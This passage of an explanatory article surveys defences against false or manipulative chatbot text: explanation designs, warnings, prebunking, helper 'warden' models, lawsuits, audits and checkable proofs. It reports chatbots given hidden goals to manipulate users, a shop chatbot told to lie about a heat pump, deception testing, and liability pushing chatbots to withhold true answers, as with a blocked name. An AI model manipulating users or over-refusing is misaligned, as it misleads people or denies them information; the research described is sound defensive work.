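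Whether it is better to show the full reasoning or arguments for and against depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, those who saw the full reasoning would accept about 712 right answers and 27 wrong ones out of 1,000. Those who saw arguments for and against would accept about 643 right answers and 23 wrong ones. They would avoid about four errors but lose 69 correct answers, which might be worthwhile for drug doses but not for homework.

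"Evaluative AI", a related design that also has a mixed record, lays out the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared it with conventional explanations in a task about reporting illegal online content, and found that it did not reduce wrongful removals when the AI made one common type of error.

Developers can't choose between explanations by asking users which ones help. Palod and colleagues' participants found the one-sided explanation helpful 83 percent of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5 percent. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and were right about 55.8 percent. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and were right about 66.7 percent. Answers were often wrong when people found the explanation unhelpful.

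### Answering before the AI does

People can ignore the cues described so far. A cognitive forcing function interrupts them, for example by hiding the AI's answer until they have given their own. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A medical checklist, for instance, may require a doctor to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. According to *AI Watchdog*, such designs reduce uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations do, at least for one-off decisions.

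In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, the 23 players agreed on an answer in their teams, then saw two AI suggestions and decided whether to change it. They got 42.8 percent of the questions right on their own and 81.7 percent after seeing the suggestions. They gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7 percent of the time. But the players were keen experts competing for points, and because every team answered first, the tournament can't show how much answering first contributed. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment also answered first, but they still didn't judge the advice well.

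Committing to an answer can also make people less willing to change it. When a team's answer was wrong and one of two AIs agreed with it, the team failed to switch to the other AI's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. Teams were more willing to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

A milder approach is to offer the user a choice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. They adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong, and their accuracy improved only when it was right. Splitting a question into smaller parts, which people answered without seeing the model's answers, didn't produce this imbalance. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people judged claims better when the system phrased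 its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or no feedback.

Designs like these take time to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to choose a less protective design.

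## Can warnings, teaching or a second AI protect people?

A shop that instructs its chatbot to mislead customers has no reason to add honest confidence ratings or links to the manufacturer's data sheet, so protection against deliberate persuasion has to work without the shop's help. Researchers have tested warnings and lessons given before a conversation, and a second AI that advises people during it.

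### A one-paragraph warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of one short paragraph. The warning said that language models can sound persuasive without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may stress one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their view on a political topic. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 on housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 on one of 15 topics.

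On average, the warning reduced attitude change by 48.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 36.8 to 59.5. It did not significantly affect people's general trust in generative AI, which fell by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100. A fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely.

The headline figure depends on the method of averaging. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage reduction for each of 32 comparisons, mostly one for each topic and type of warning, and then pooled the percentages. When they pooled the reductions in points instead, the average was 2.06. Attitudes in the control groups moved by 8.42 points on average, so by this measure the warning removed about a quarter of the change rather than half.

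The two results can differ because some topics moved people much more than others. Suppose the chatbot moves people by 4 points on one topic and 16 on another, and the warning cuts this to 2 and 13. The reductions are 50 and 19 percent, which average about 34 percent. But the average reduction in points is 2.5, which is 25 percent of the average effect of 10 points. The pooled figures, 2.06 and 8.42, also weight the topics slightly differently.

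Both percentages may be too low for another reason. The chatbot usually argued against the participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nobody argues with them. Some of the 8.42 points may come from this tendency, which a warning about persuasion would not prevent.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar effect with a more specific notice. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 with only an "AI-generated" label. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position to argue for and the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

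That notice requires an honest campaign, since only the campaign knows what it told the chatbot. A general warning can come from anyone, such as a school or a browser maker. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some people which side the chatbot would take, and this worked no better than the general warning alone. People apparently don't need to know the hidden instructions to resist them, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

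### When the chatbot is right

These experiments used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning protects factual beliefs, or whether it also makes people resist accurate persuasion, such as a chatbot's debunking of a conspiracy theory.

The closest evidence suggests that warning people about an AI can make it less persuasive even when it is accurate. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds under instructions not to deceive. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, along with true details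 about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive. Those who read this warning corrected their beliefs 28 percent less and trusted AI slightly less. They also wrote more and argued back more.

A warning of partisan bias gives people a reason to defend their side, which the paragraph by Orchinik and Rand does not. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a neutral notice saying that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts, and the correction was significantly stronger with that notice than with the partisan ones. So the wording matters, and this seems true of warnings about unintentional errors too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people doing medical tasks followed fewer wrong suggestions when a message stressed how often the AI was wrong instead of how often it was right.

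If a warning weakened accurate and misleading arguments equally, showing it in every conversation would do more harm than good. Suppose 10 of every 100 conversations are misleading and the other 90 are accurate, each would move someone's belief by 10 points, and the warning halves every effect. The warning would then prevent 50 points of movement towards falsehoods and 450 points towards the truth.

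### Teaching people the techniques

A warning to be careful gives people little to look for. Prebunking teaches people about manipulation techniques, such as scare stories or false experts, before they encounter them. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to what people see online in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*.

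The best evidence for prebunking is the analysis of 33 experiments by Simchon and colleagues, which found better judgement without more general disbelief. But Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the experiments all came from the same extended research group. Critics including Higham had earlier reanalysed eight studies and concluded that the lessons only made people more sceptical. If the group's false examples were unrealistically easy to recognise, the training would look effective in all 33 experiments, and a thirty-fourth with the same kind of examples would add little. (Stafford also counts the work of Hoes and colleagues against prebunking, but they tested other safeguards.)

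Even if the lessons work, people forget them. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the protection lasts a week or somewhat longer, and three months or more with brief reminders. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five studies of three kinds of lesson and argues that how long the protection lasts depends largely on memory.

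Researchers have usually chosen the techniques for these lessons themselves. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead took them from 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had fact-checked in 51 languages. GPT-4o listed up to five persuasion tactics in each claim. Two researchers merged the roughly 28,000 resulting descriptions into 48 strategies and sorted these into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 percent of claims. Conspiracy theories, fear and invented information tended to occur together.

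These counts can't show which techniques are signs of falsehood. Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3 percent of the claims true, so the collection provides very little evidence of how often true claims use the same techniques. A doctor's accurate advice also appeals to authority. Guo and colleagues allowed for this in the lesson by including a reminder that a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false.

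The study tested the lesson on 749 American adults. Some participants read about the 13 groups, how common each was and which ones went together, practised on three claims with feedback, and read the reminder. Others got only part of this, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. Seven of the claims were true, and GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones.

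On the main measure, the full lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.80) and barely changed on familiar ones. The area under the curve rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which just reached statistical significance before any correction for multiple tests.

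Belief in true claims stayed the same, which is good evidence that the lesson didn't make people cynical, as misinformation can. But about 15 percent of people dropped out of the groups that learned the strategies, compared with 8 percent of the others, so those who finished may have been more motivated. Participants also rated their familiarity with each topic after the lesson, so the lesson could have affected those ratings.

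The lesson helped language models much more. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play American adults and rate claims about events after its training data ended. The full lesson widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.77 to 2.06 points. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring it only on claims it reported knowing nothing about. The strategies without the reminder cut its gap from 0.88 to 0.44 points, because the model started to doubt true claims. With the reminder, the gap was 1.96 points. Anyone who gives a model a list of manipulation techniques to watch for should probably include that reminder.

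Guo and colleagues are not publishing the lesson, because it could help people write more convincing falsehoods. This is reasonable for a research team, but a school or public broadcaster couldn't teach the lesson widely and keep it secret.

Another approach is to teach people how language models work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which people play a model in training, predicting words and choosing the replies that earn the highest reward. The 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended a hotel. Players had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded than people who had watched a video on the history of AI. (If the chatbot would otherwise have persuaded 50 percent of them, it would now persuade 37 percent.) The result was only just statistically significant, and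 persuasion fell for the charity request as well as for the dubious request that gave no cause.

### A private adviser

People can forget a lesson or fail to see that it applies. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a second model, called a warden, that follows the conversation. After each message from the assistant, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences that explains what looks suspicious and suggests what to do. It can't block or change the assistant's messages, and the user makes the decision.

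In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI assistant: whom to hire, which folders to let a coding assistant open, which strategy to present to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal that conflicted with the user's interests. Half of the experimental conditions had no warden. In those, the manipulative assistant achieved its hidden goal 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.4 percent when there was a warden. The warden reduced the rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the tasks and by 19 points in hiring, though the hiring result could be due to chance.

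The warden also interfered with honest assistants, whose success fell by 8.6 points. When an honest assistant recommended the investment with the best expected return, the warden sometimes treated the recommendation as pressure. Some of the drop did little harm, because users who refused a coding assistant access to a folder often offered to send it the specific file it needed.

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. Half of the assistants in the experiment were manipulative. If 100 in every 1,000 were, the same rates would mean 35 fewer manipulated decisions, but also about 77 fewer good decisions with honest assistants. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the benefit and the harm are equal when roughly one assistant in five is manipulative. A warden therefore makes more sense for someone about to spend thousands on a heat pump in a shop's chat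 window than for someone asking a general chatbot about recipes.

*AI Watchdog* tested a similar helper, an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when it detects manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that slipped in flattery, brand favouritism and other manipulation. The table shows how often people followed the manipulative suggestions.

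| Help from the watchdog | Suggestions followed |
|---|---:|
| None | 71.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% |
| Lesson beforehand, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only alerts that users could dismiss made a significant difference. With them, 13 percent of people chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than its neighbour, compared with 50 percent without help. Making people write a reply did not add protection, although a forced pause has helped in one-off decisions. Each group had only 30 people, so the ranking of the four kinds of help is uncertain.

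The alerts changed what people did without making them better at pointing out manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. They may have responded more to the alerts themselves than to the reasons for them. That would be a problem, because about a third of the alerts came on messages where the researchers had planned no manipulation. The results cover only manipulative suggestions, so they don't show how much good advice people rejected.

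### Who would supply the helper?

The shop could offer a second AI on its own website to check the chatbot's claims, but a shop that instructs its chatbot to lie could also instruct the checker to approve those lies. The company that made the chatbot's model has less interest in selling heat pumps, though it wants to keep the shop as a customer. *AI Watchdog* argues for an independent monitor that doesn't share the chatbot provider's incentives. A consumer organisation or a browser maker could supply one.

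A helper that is independent of the shop may still be untrustworthy. A free helper might earn commissions from a rival shop, and its warnings would then be a way to win customers for that rival. Wachowiak and colleagues also worry that a warden could be more suspicious of some values or groups of people than others. Participants in their study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 after a few short conversations, although most had little experience of anything like it. Someone could easily use a helper to mislead people who trust it that readily.

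A helper also has to read private conversations. *AI Watchdog* uses an open-weight model so that a later version could run on the user's own computer, but the prototype sent each exchange to a model hosted by the researchers. A small model might be enough. In simulations where AI models played the users, Wachowiak and colleagues found that manipulative assistants succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a helper, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. The simulated users followed the helper's advice much more closely than real people did, so these figures are more useful for comparing helpers than for predicting how well they protect people.

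Running the helper AI at home protects privacy but doesn't show that its advice is good. To show that, an independent tester would have to try it on both manipulative and honest conversations, then publish how often it misses manipulation and how often it raises false alarms. Both rates are needed because a helper that raised the alarm in every conversation would catch every manipulator but also flag every honest conversation.

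Even a well-tested helper of this kind could miss the lie about the Marlow 40. Wachowiak and colleagues told their warden to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims and growing pressure after a refusal. A chatbot that calmly states a limit of −25 °C applies none of this pressure, and a small model is unlikely to have learned that the real limit is −10 °C. To catch the lie, the helper would have to look up the manufacturer's data sheet, and if it could do that, the homeowner could have asked it about the pump instead of the chatbot.

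## What can courts, regulators and professions do?

A warning comes too late for a homeowner who has already bought the wrong heat pump, but they may be able to claim compensation. Different rules apply to the company that built the model, the shop that ran the chatbot, and any professional who signed the text. The risk of having to pay compensation may also lead them to check text before anyone relies on it.

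### Suing the company behind the model

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. By June 2026, law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine American suits over AI-written text (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The table shows three American cases and a German one. For the two pending American cases, it gives the false text alleged in each complaint.

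| Case | False text | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host faced an accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google, Minnesota | The state attorney general was suing a solar company | Back in state court since January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | An activist had a criminal record and joined the 2021 Capitol riot | Google failed to get the case dismissed in July 2026 |
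| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers ran subscription traps | Injunction against Google in May 2026, which Google said it would appeal |

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, explains why Mark Walters lost his defamation case. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false statement that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl doubted the accusation and found within 90 minutes that it was invented. The court found that a reader who knew how ChatGPT behaved and had seen its disclaimers would not have taken the text as fact. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no losses.

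Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters could not prove even negligence. He argued that it was careless to release a model known to hallucinate, but the court said this reasoning would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it was.

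Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, suits like this one are pointless. But Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. In a post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even when readers realise there is a considerable risk that it is wrong. Experiments by Jones and colleagues support this, since most unsure participants still followed an adviser they knew had been wrong every time.

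Wolf River, a solar installer, has a stronger case. It alleges in its complaint that none of the pages cited in Google's AI Overview mentioned a suit by the attorney general, and that one worried customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. It puts its total losses at $110 million to $210 million. Volokh notes in *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. The January ruling sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline by nearly two months. It did not address the false text.

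Robby Starbuck's suit concerns 22 statements from Google's AI products. Google relied on the Georgia court's ruling in Walters, but Judge Meghan Adams explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) that, unlike that court, she had no evidence about which disclaimers readers saw. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the people responsible read those letters and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

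The ruling is a small victory for Starbuck, because a Delaware court at this stage considers only whether a claim is possible. Some of his allegations look weak. He says that 2,843,917 people received falsehoods about him and that Google deliberately engineered its AI against its political opponents, but his source for both is the chatbot. The audience figure may be another hallucination, because a language model normally has no record of other people's conversations. Adams called the allegation of deliberate engineering "sensational" but declined to reject it without evidence. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

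The Munich court went further than any of the American courts and held Google liable for an AI overview that had confused two publishers with other, disreputable companies. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The judges replied that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. Their view of readers is realistic, since most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source link.

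According to the editors' headnotes to a judgment by the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026), AI overviews are Google's own content, so the legal protections for search engines and hosting services don't apply. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that one of the court's reasons was that victims would otherwise have had no remedy, because some of the claims in the overviews appeared in no source. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds the same principle in a second German decision, that a provider is generally liable for AI output that people understand as the provider's own statement.

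American law has a similar protection, Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not cover text a company's own model generates.

### False personal data and false accuracy claims

People can also challenge false output under European data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The campaign group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in April 2024 over a wrong birthday. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block information about the person more broadly. In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint after ChatGPT told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his sons. ChatGPT had mixed this false claim with true details about his family and home town.

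Holmen does not need to show actual malice or lost business under these rules. But a correction ordered by a regulator is technically hard to make, because the model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer can edit. Adding web search can change the answer without removing the model's tendency to produce the old one.

Consumer law can apply to developers' claims about their products. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures. Such enforcement targets false accuracy claims, which are usually easier to test than millions of separate answers.

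People have also sued over answers from chatbots. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led a man to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He would presumably have to show that the advice caused the delay, which is harder than showing that the advice was wrong.

### The company that runs the chatbot

The shop with the heat pump chatbot is in a weaker legal position than the company that built the model, because the shop made a sale to a customer who was relying on the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The airline's actual policy did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot had linked to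 the correct policy, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It applied the ordinary rule on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a company to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses bear the cost of policies their chatbots invent.

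The homeowner told the chatbot about the −18 °C nights, so falsely stating a limit of −25 °C would be a straightforward misrepresentation. The true but misleading reply about the warranty and satisfied owners is harder to challenge under a rule that prohibits only false statements. EU law on unfair commercial practices also covers a presentation that is likely to deceive the average consumer into a purchase "even if the information is factually correct". Under that rule, a court could find against the shop even if every sentence were true, although the homeowner would need a copy of the chat.

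Small awards may not deter a shop that lies to its customers. Suppose it earns €1,500 on each unsuitable pump, and a customer who sues wins €6,000. If one misled customer in ten sues, the lie costs the shop €600 per sale and is still profitable. The shop loses money only if more than one in four sue. A regulator that can act for all the customers at once deters such a shop more than a slightly larger award would.

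### People who sign the text

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are based on existing law or on serious grounds for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which led to the $5,000 fine mentioned earlier, two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT invented. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Penalties can now be heavier. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who relied on fictitious citations in three filings. A federal judge barred the lawyer from representing the clients in that case and ordered a payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs.

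The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such cases, which held 2,334 when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* on 23 November. The number of new cases fell during 2026:

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| October to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

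The last figure may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions from those weeks. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and says there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Fear of sanctions may have contributed too, but the count doesn't show how much of the decline is due to each cause.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database also can't show how many false citations go unnoticed, because it mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An invented case is easy to expose because a search finds nothing, but a false description of a real case takes longer to check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which lawyers admitted using AI without verifying its citations. Their corrected brief removed the quotation marks from invented quotations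 but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

Some courts now require filers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new state rule that requires filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites research that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in specialised legal tools that search real documents, so people who use these tools still need to read the cases they cite.

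Professional duties can also cover persuasion. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a Bureau of Investigative Journalism search found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, to secure the highest sentence. A check for invented facts might have found nothing wrong with the statement, but the Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The court left the four-year sentence in place, and the police force removed the officer from frontline duty.

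Sanctions on professionals miss most of the people involved. Hicks notes that the majority of cases in Charlotin's database concern people representing themselves. They have no licence to lose and often can't afford a lawyer. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking citations against court records. These tools probably help people who made an honest mistake more than a fine would.

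Outside court, there may be no opposing party checking for false references. In 2025, Deloitte delivered a report on welfare compliance to the Australian government for about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic who read the published report noticed the errors. Deloitte then issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations had not changed. A contract and public embarrassment led to the refund, without a court ruling.

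### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can estimate how often a model makes things up by testing it on thousands of questions, sometimes with access that the public lacks. Checking one brief at a time doesn't reveal that rate. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

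It is unclear whether these audits will cover false or persuasive text. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An audit of internal controls might only confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures, so a company could pass even if its chatbot gives wrong voting deadlines.

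Anthropic and OpenAI already let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six staff from the nonprofit METR have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive people in pursuit of a goal, which is close to what Shi and colleagues call strategic deception. Testing for this is different from measuring how often a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong.

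An audit useful to ordinary readers would report how often the model gives false answers and how often it withholds answers it could have got right. It would also test the model with system prompts that tell it to mislead. The results still wouldn't cover a shop's chatbot built on the model, because the chatbot runs on instructions the auditor has never seen.

### Proofs that a computer can check

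In mathematics, readers sometimes don't need to trust the author, because a computer can check the proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, the Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

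Lean is a programming language for proofs. The author writes each step in code, and a small program, the kernel, accepts the step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel rejects an invalid argument however fluent it is. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one described in the paper, but that usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

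About 325 of the 722 manuscripts had such code, so mathematicians had to check the other 400 or so in the usual way. The three withdrawals are 0.4 percent of the collection, which is a poor estimate of the error rate because it counts only errors that someone found within a day.

Authors may not understand their own proofs, even when the proofs are correct. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the rules in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), each submission to the next conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many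 as each of the two previous conferences received, so reviewers have good reason to want a quick test of understanding.

The video and the proof code test different things. Someone can clearly explain a proof that contains a sign error, and the kernel can accept a proof that nobody can explain. Most everyday claims can't be fully tested in either way. Software can confirm that a court case exists, but a person or another fallible model has to judge whether a brief describes it fairly. The Marlow 40's temperature limit can't be derived from axioms, so the best available check is still the manufacturer's data sheet.

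### When a company answers too little

Liability gives companies a reason to check their chatbots' answers, but also a reason to withhold them, because a company pays for a false accusation and usually pays nothing for refusing to give a true answer. Suppose a chatbot company earns 1 cent from each correct answer about a named person and loses €100 on average in claims and legal fees from each false one. By the same scoring rule as before, answering is profitable only if the chatbot is more than 99.99 percent likely to be right. A chatbot that is right 99.9 percent of the time would therefore decline to answer, and users would lose 999 true answers for each false one avoided.

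That loss might be acceptable when someone asks whether a person is a murderer, but not when they ask what date a senator took office. The problem is that the company bears much of the harm from errors but receives only part of the benefit that correct answers bring to users and the public.

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped in the middle of a reply when it had to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in that case. Blocking his name stopped the falsehood, but it also blocked the true story and any answer about other people called Brian Hood.

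Companies would be under less pressure to refuse to answer if their duty began only when someone reported a specific falsehood, because they would not have to guarantee every sentence in advance. Such a duty is hard to carry out well. Starbuck, for example, complains of 22 statements that include several different invented crimes. A filter for the first statement would not have caught the rest, and a filter for his name would have repeated the Hood problem.

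### Free speech and defendants out of reach

In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that American courts should hold the companies accountable for harm caused by their chatbots' text. Free-speech law limits how far courts can go. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to treat false statements in general as unprotected. Legislators therefore can't simply ban false chatbot answers, though they can act against narrower wrongs such as fraud and defamation. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Users also have an interest in receiving information, which a company that fears lawsuits may withhold.

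Legal scholars disagree about how seriously defamation claims threaten AI companies. John Goldberg of Harvard agrees with Volokh that these companies are substantially more exposed to such claims than traditional internet platforms. But according to Volokh, in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Goldberg considers the prospects "in some ways less grim" than Volokh does. Nine American suits had been counted by June 2026, a small number given that more than a billion people use AI.

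A larger gap is that many falsehoods have no obvious plaintiff. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive settings would produce about seven inaccurate claims per conversation. A wrong figure about immigration or housing doesn't damage any particular person's reputation, and the reader hasn't bought anything. Defamation and consumer law would therefore not cover most of those claims, even if every court followed the Munich court.

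Courts also need a defendant they can reach. The threat of a €250,000 fine works on Google because Google does business in Germany. It would do little to deter the operators of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, or an anonymous person running a downloaded model at home. The Munich approach partly solves this problem by holding a company that publishes an AI summary responsible for it, even if someone abroad planted the falsehood. This helps when the falsehood names a person or a business and reaches readers through a large company's product.

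The homeowner's claim is useful only if the shop can be found and made to pay. If the shop sold the Marlow 40 through a website registered abroad and closed the site before the first hard frost, the homeowner could win on every point in court and still have nobody to collect from.
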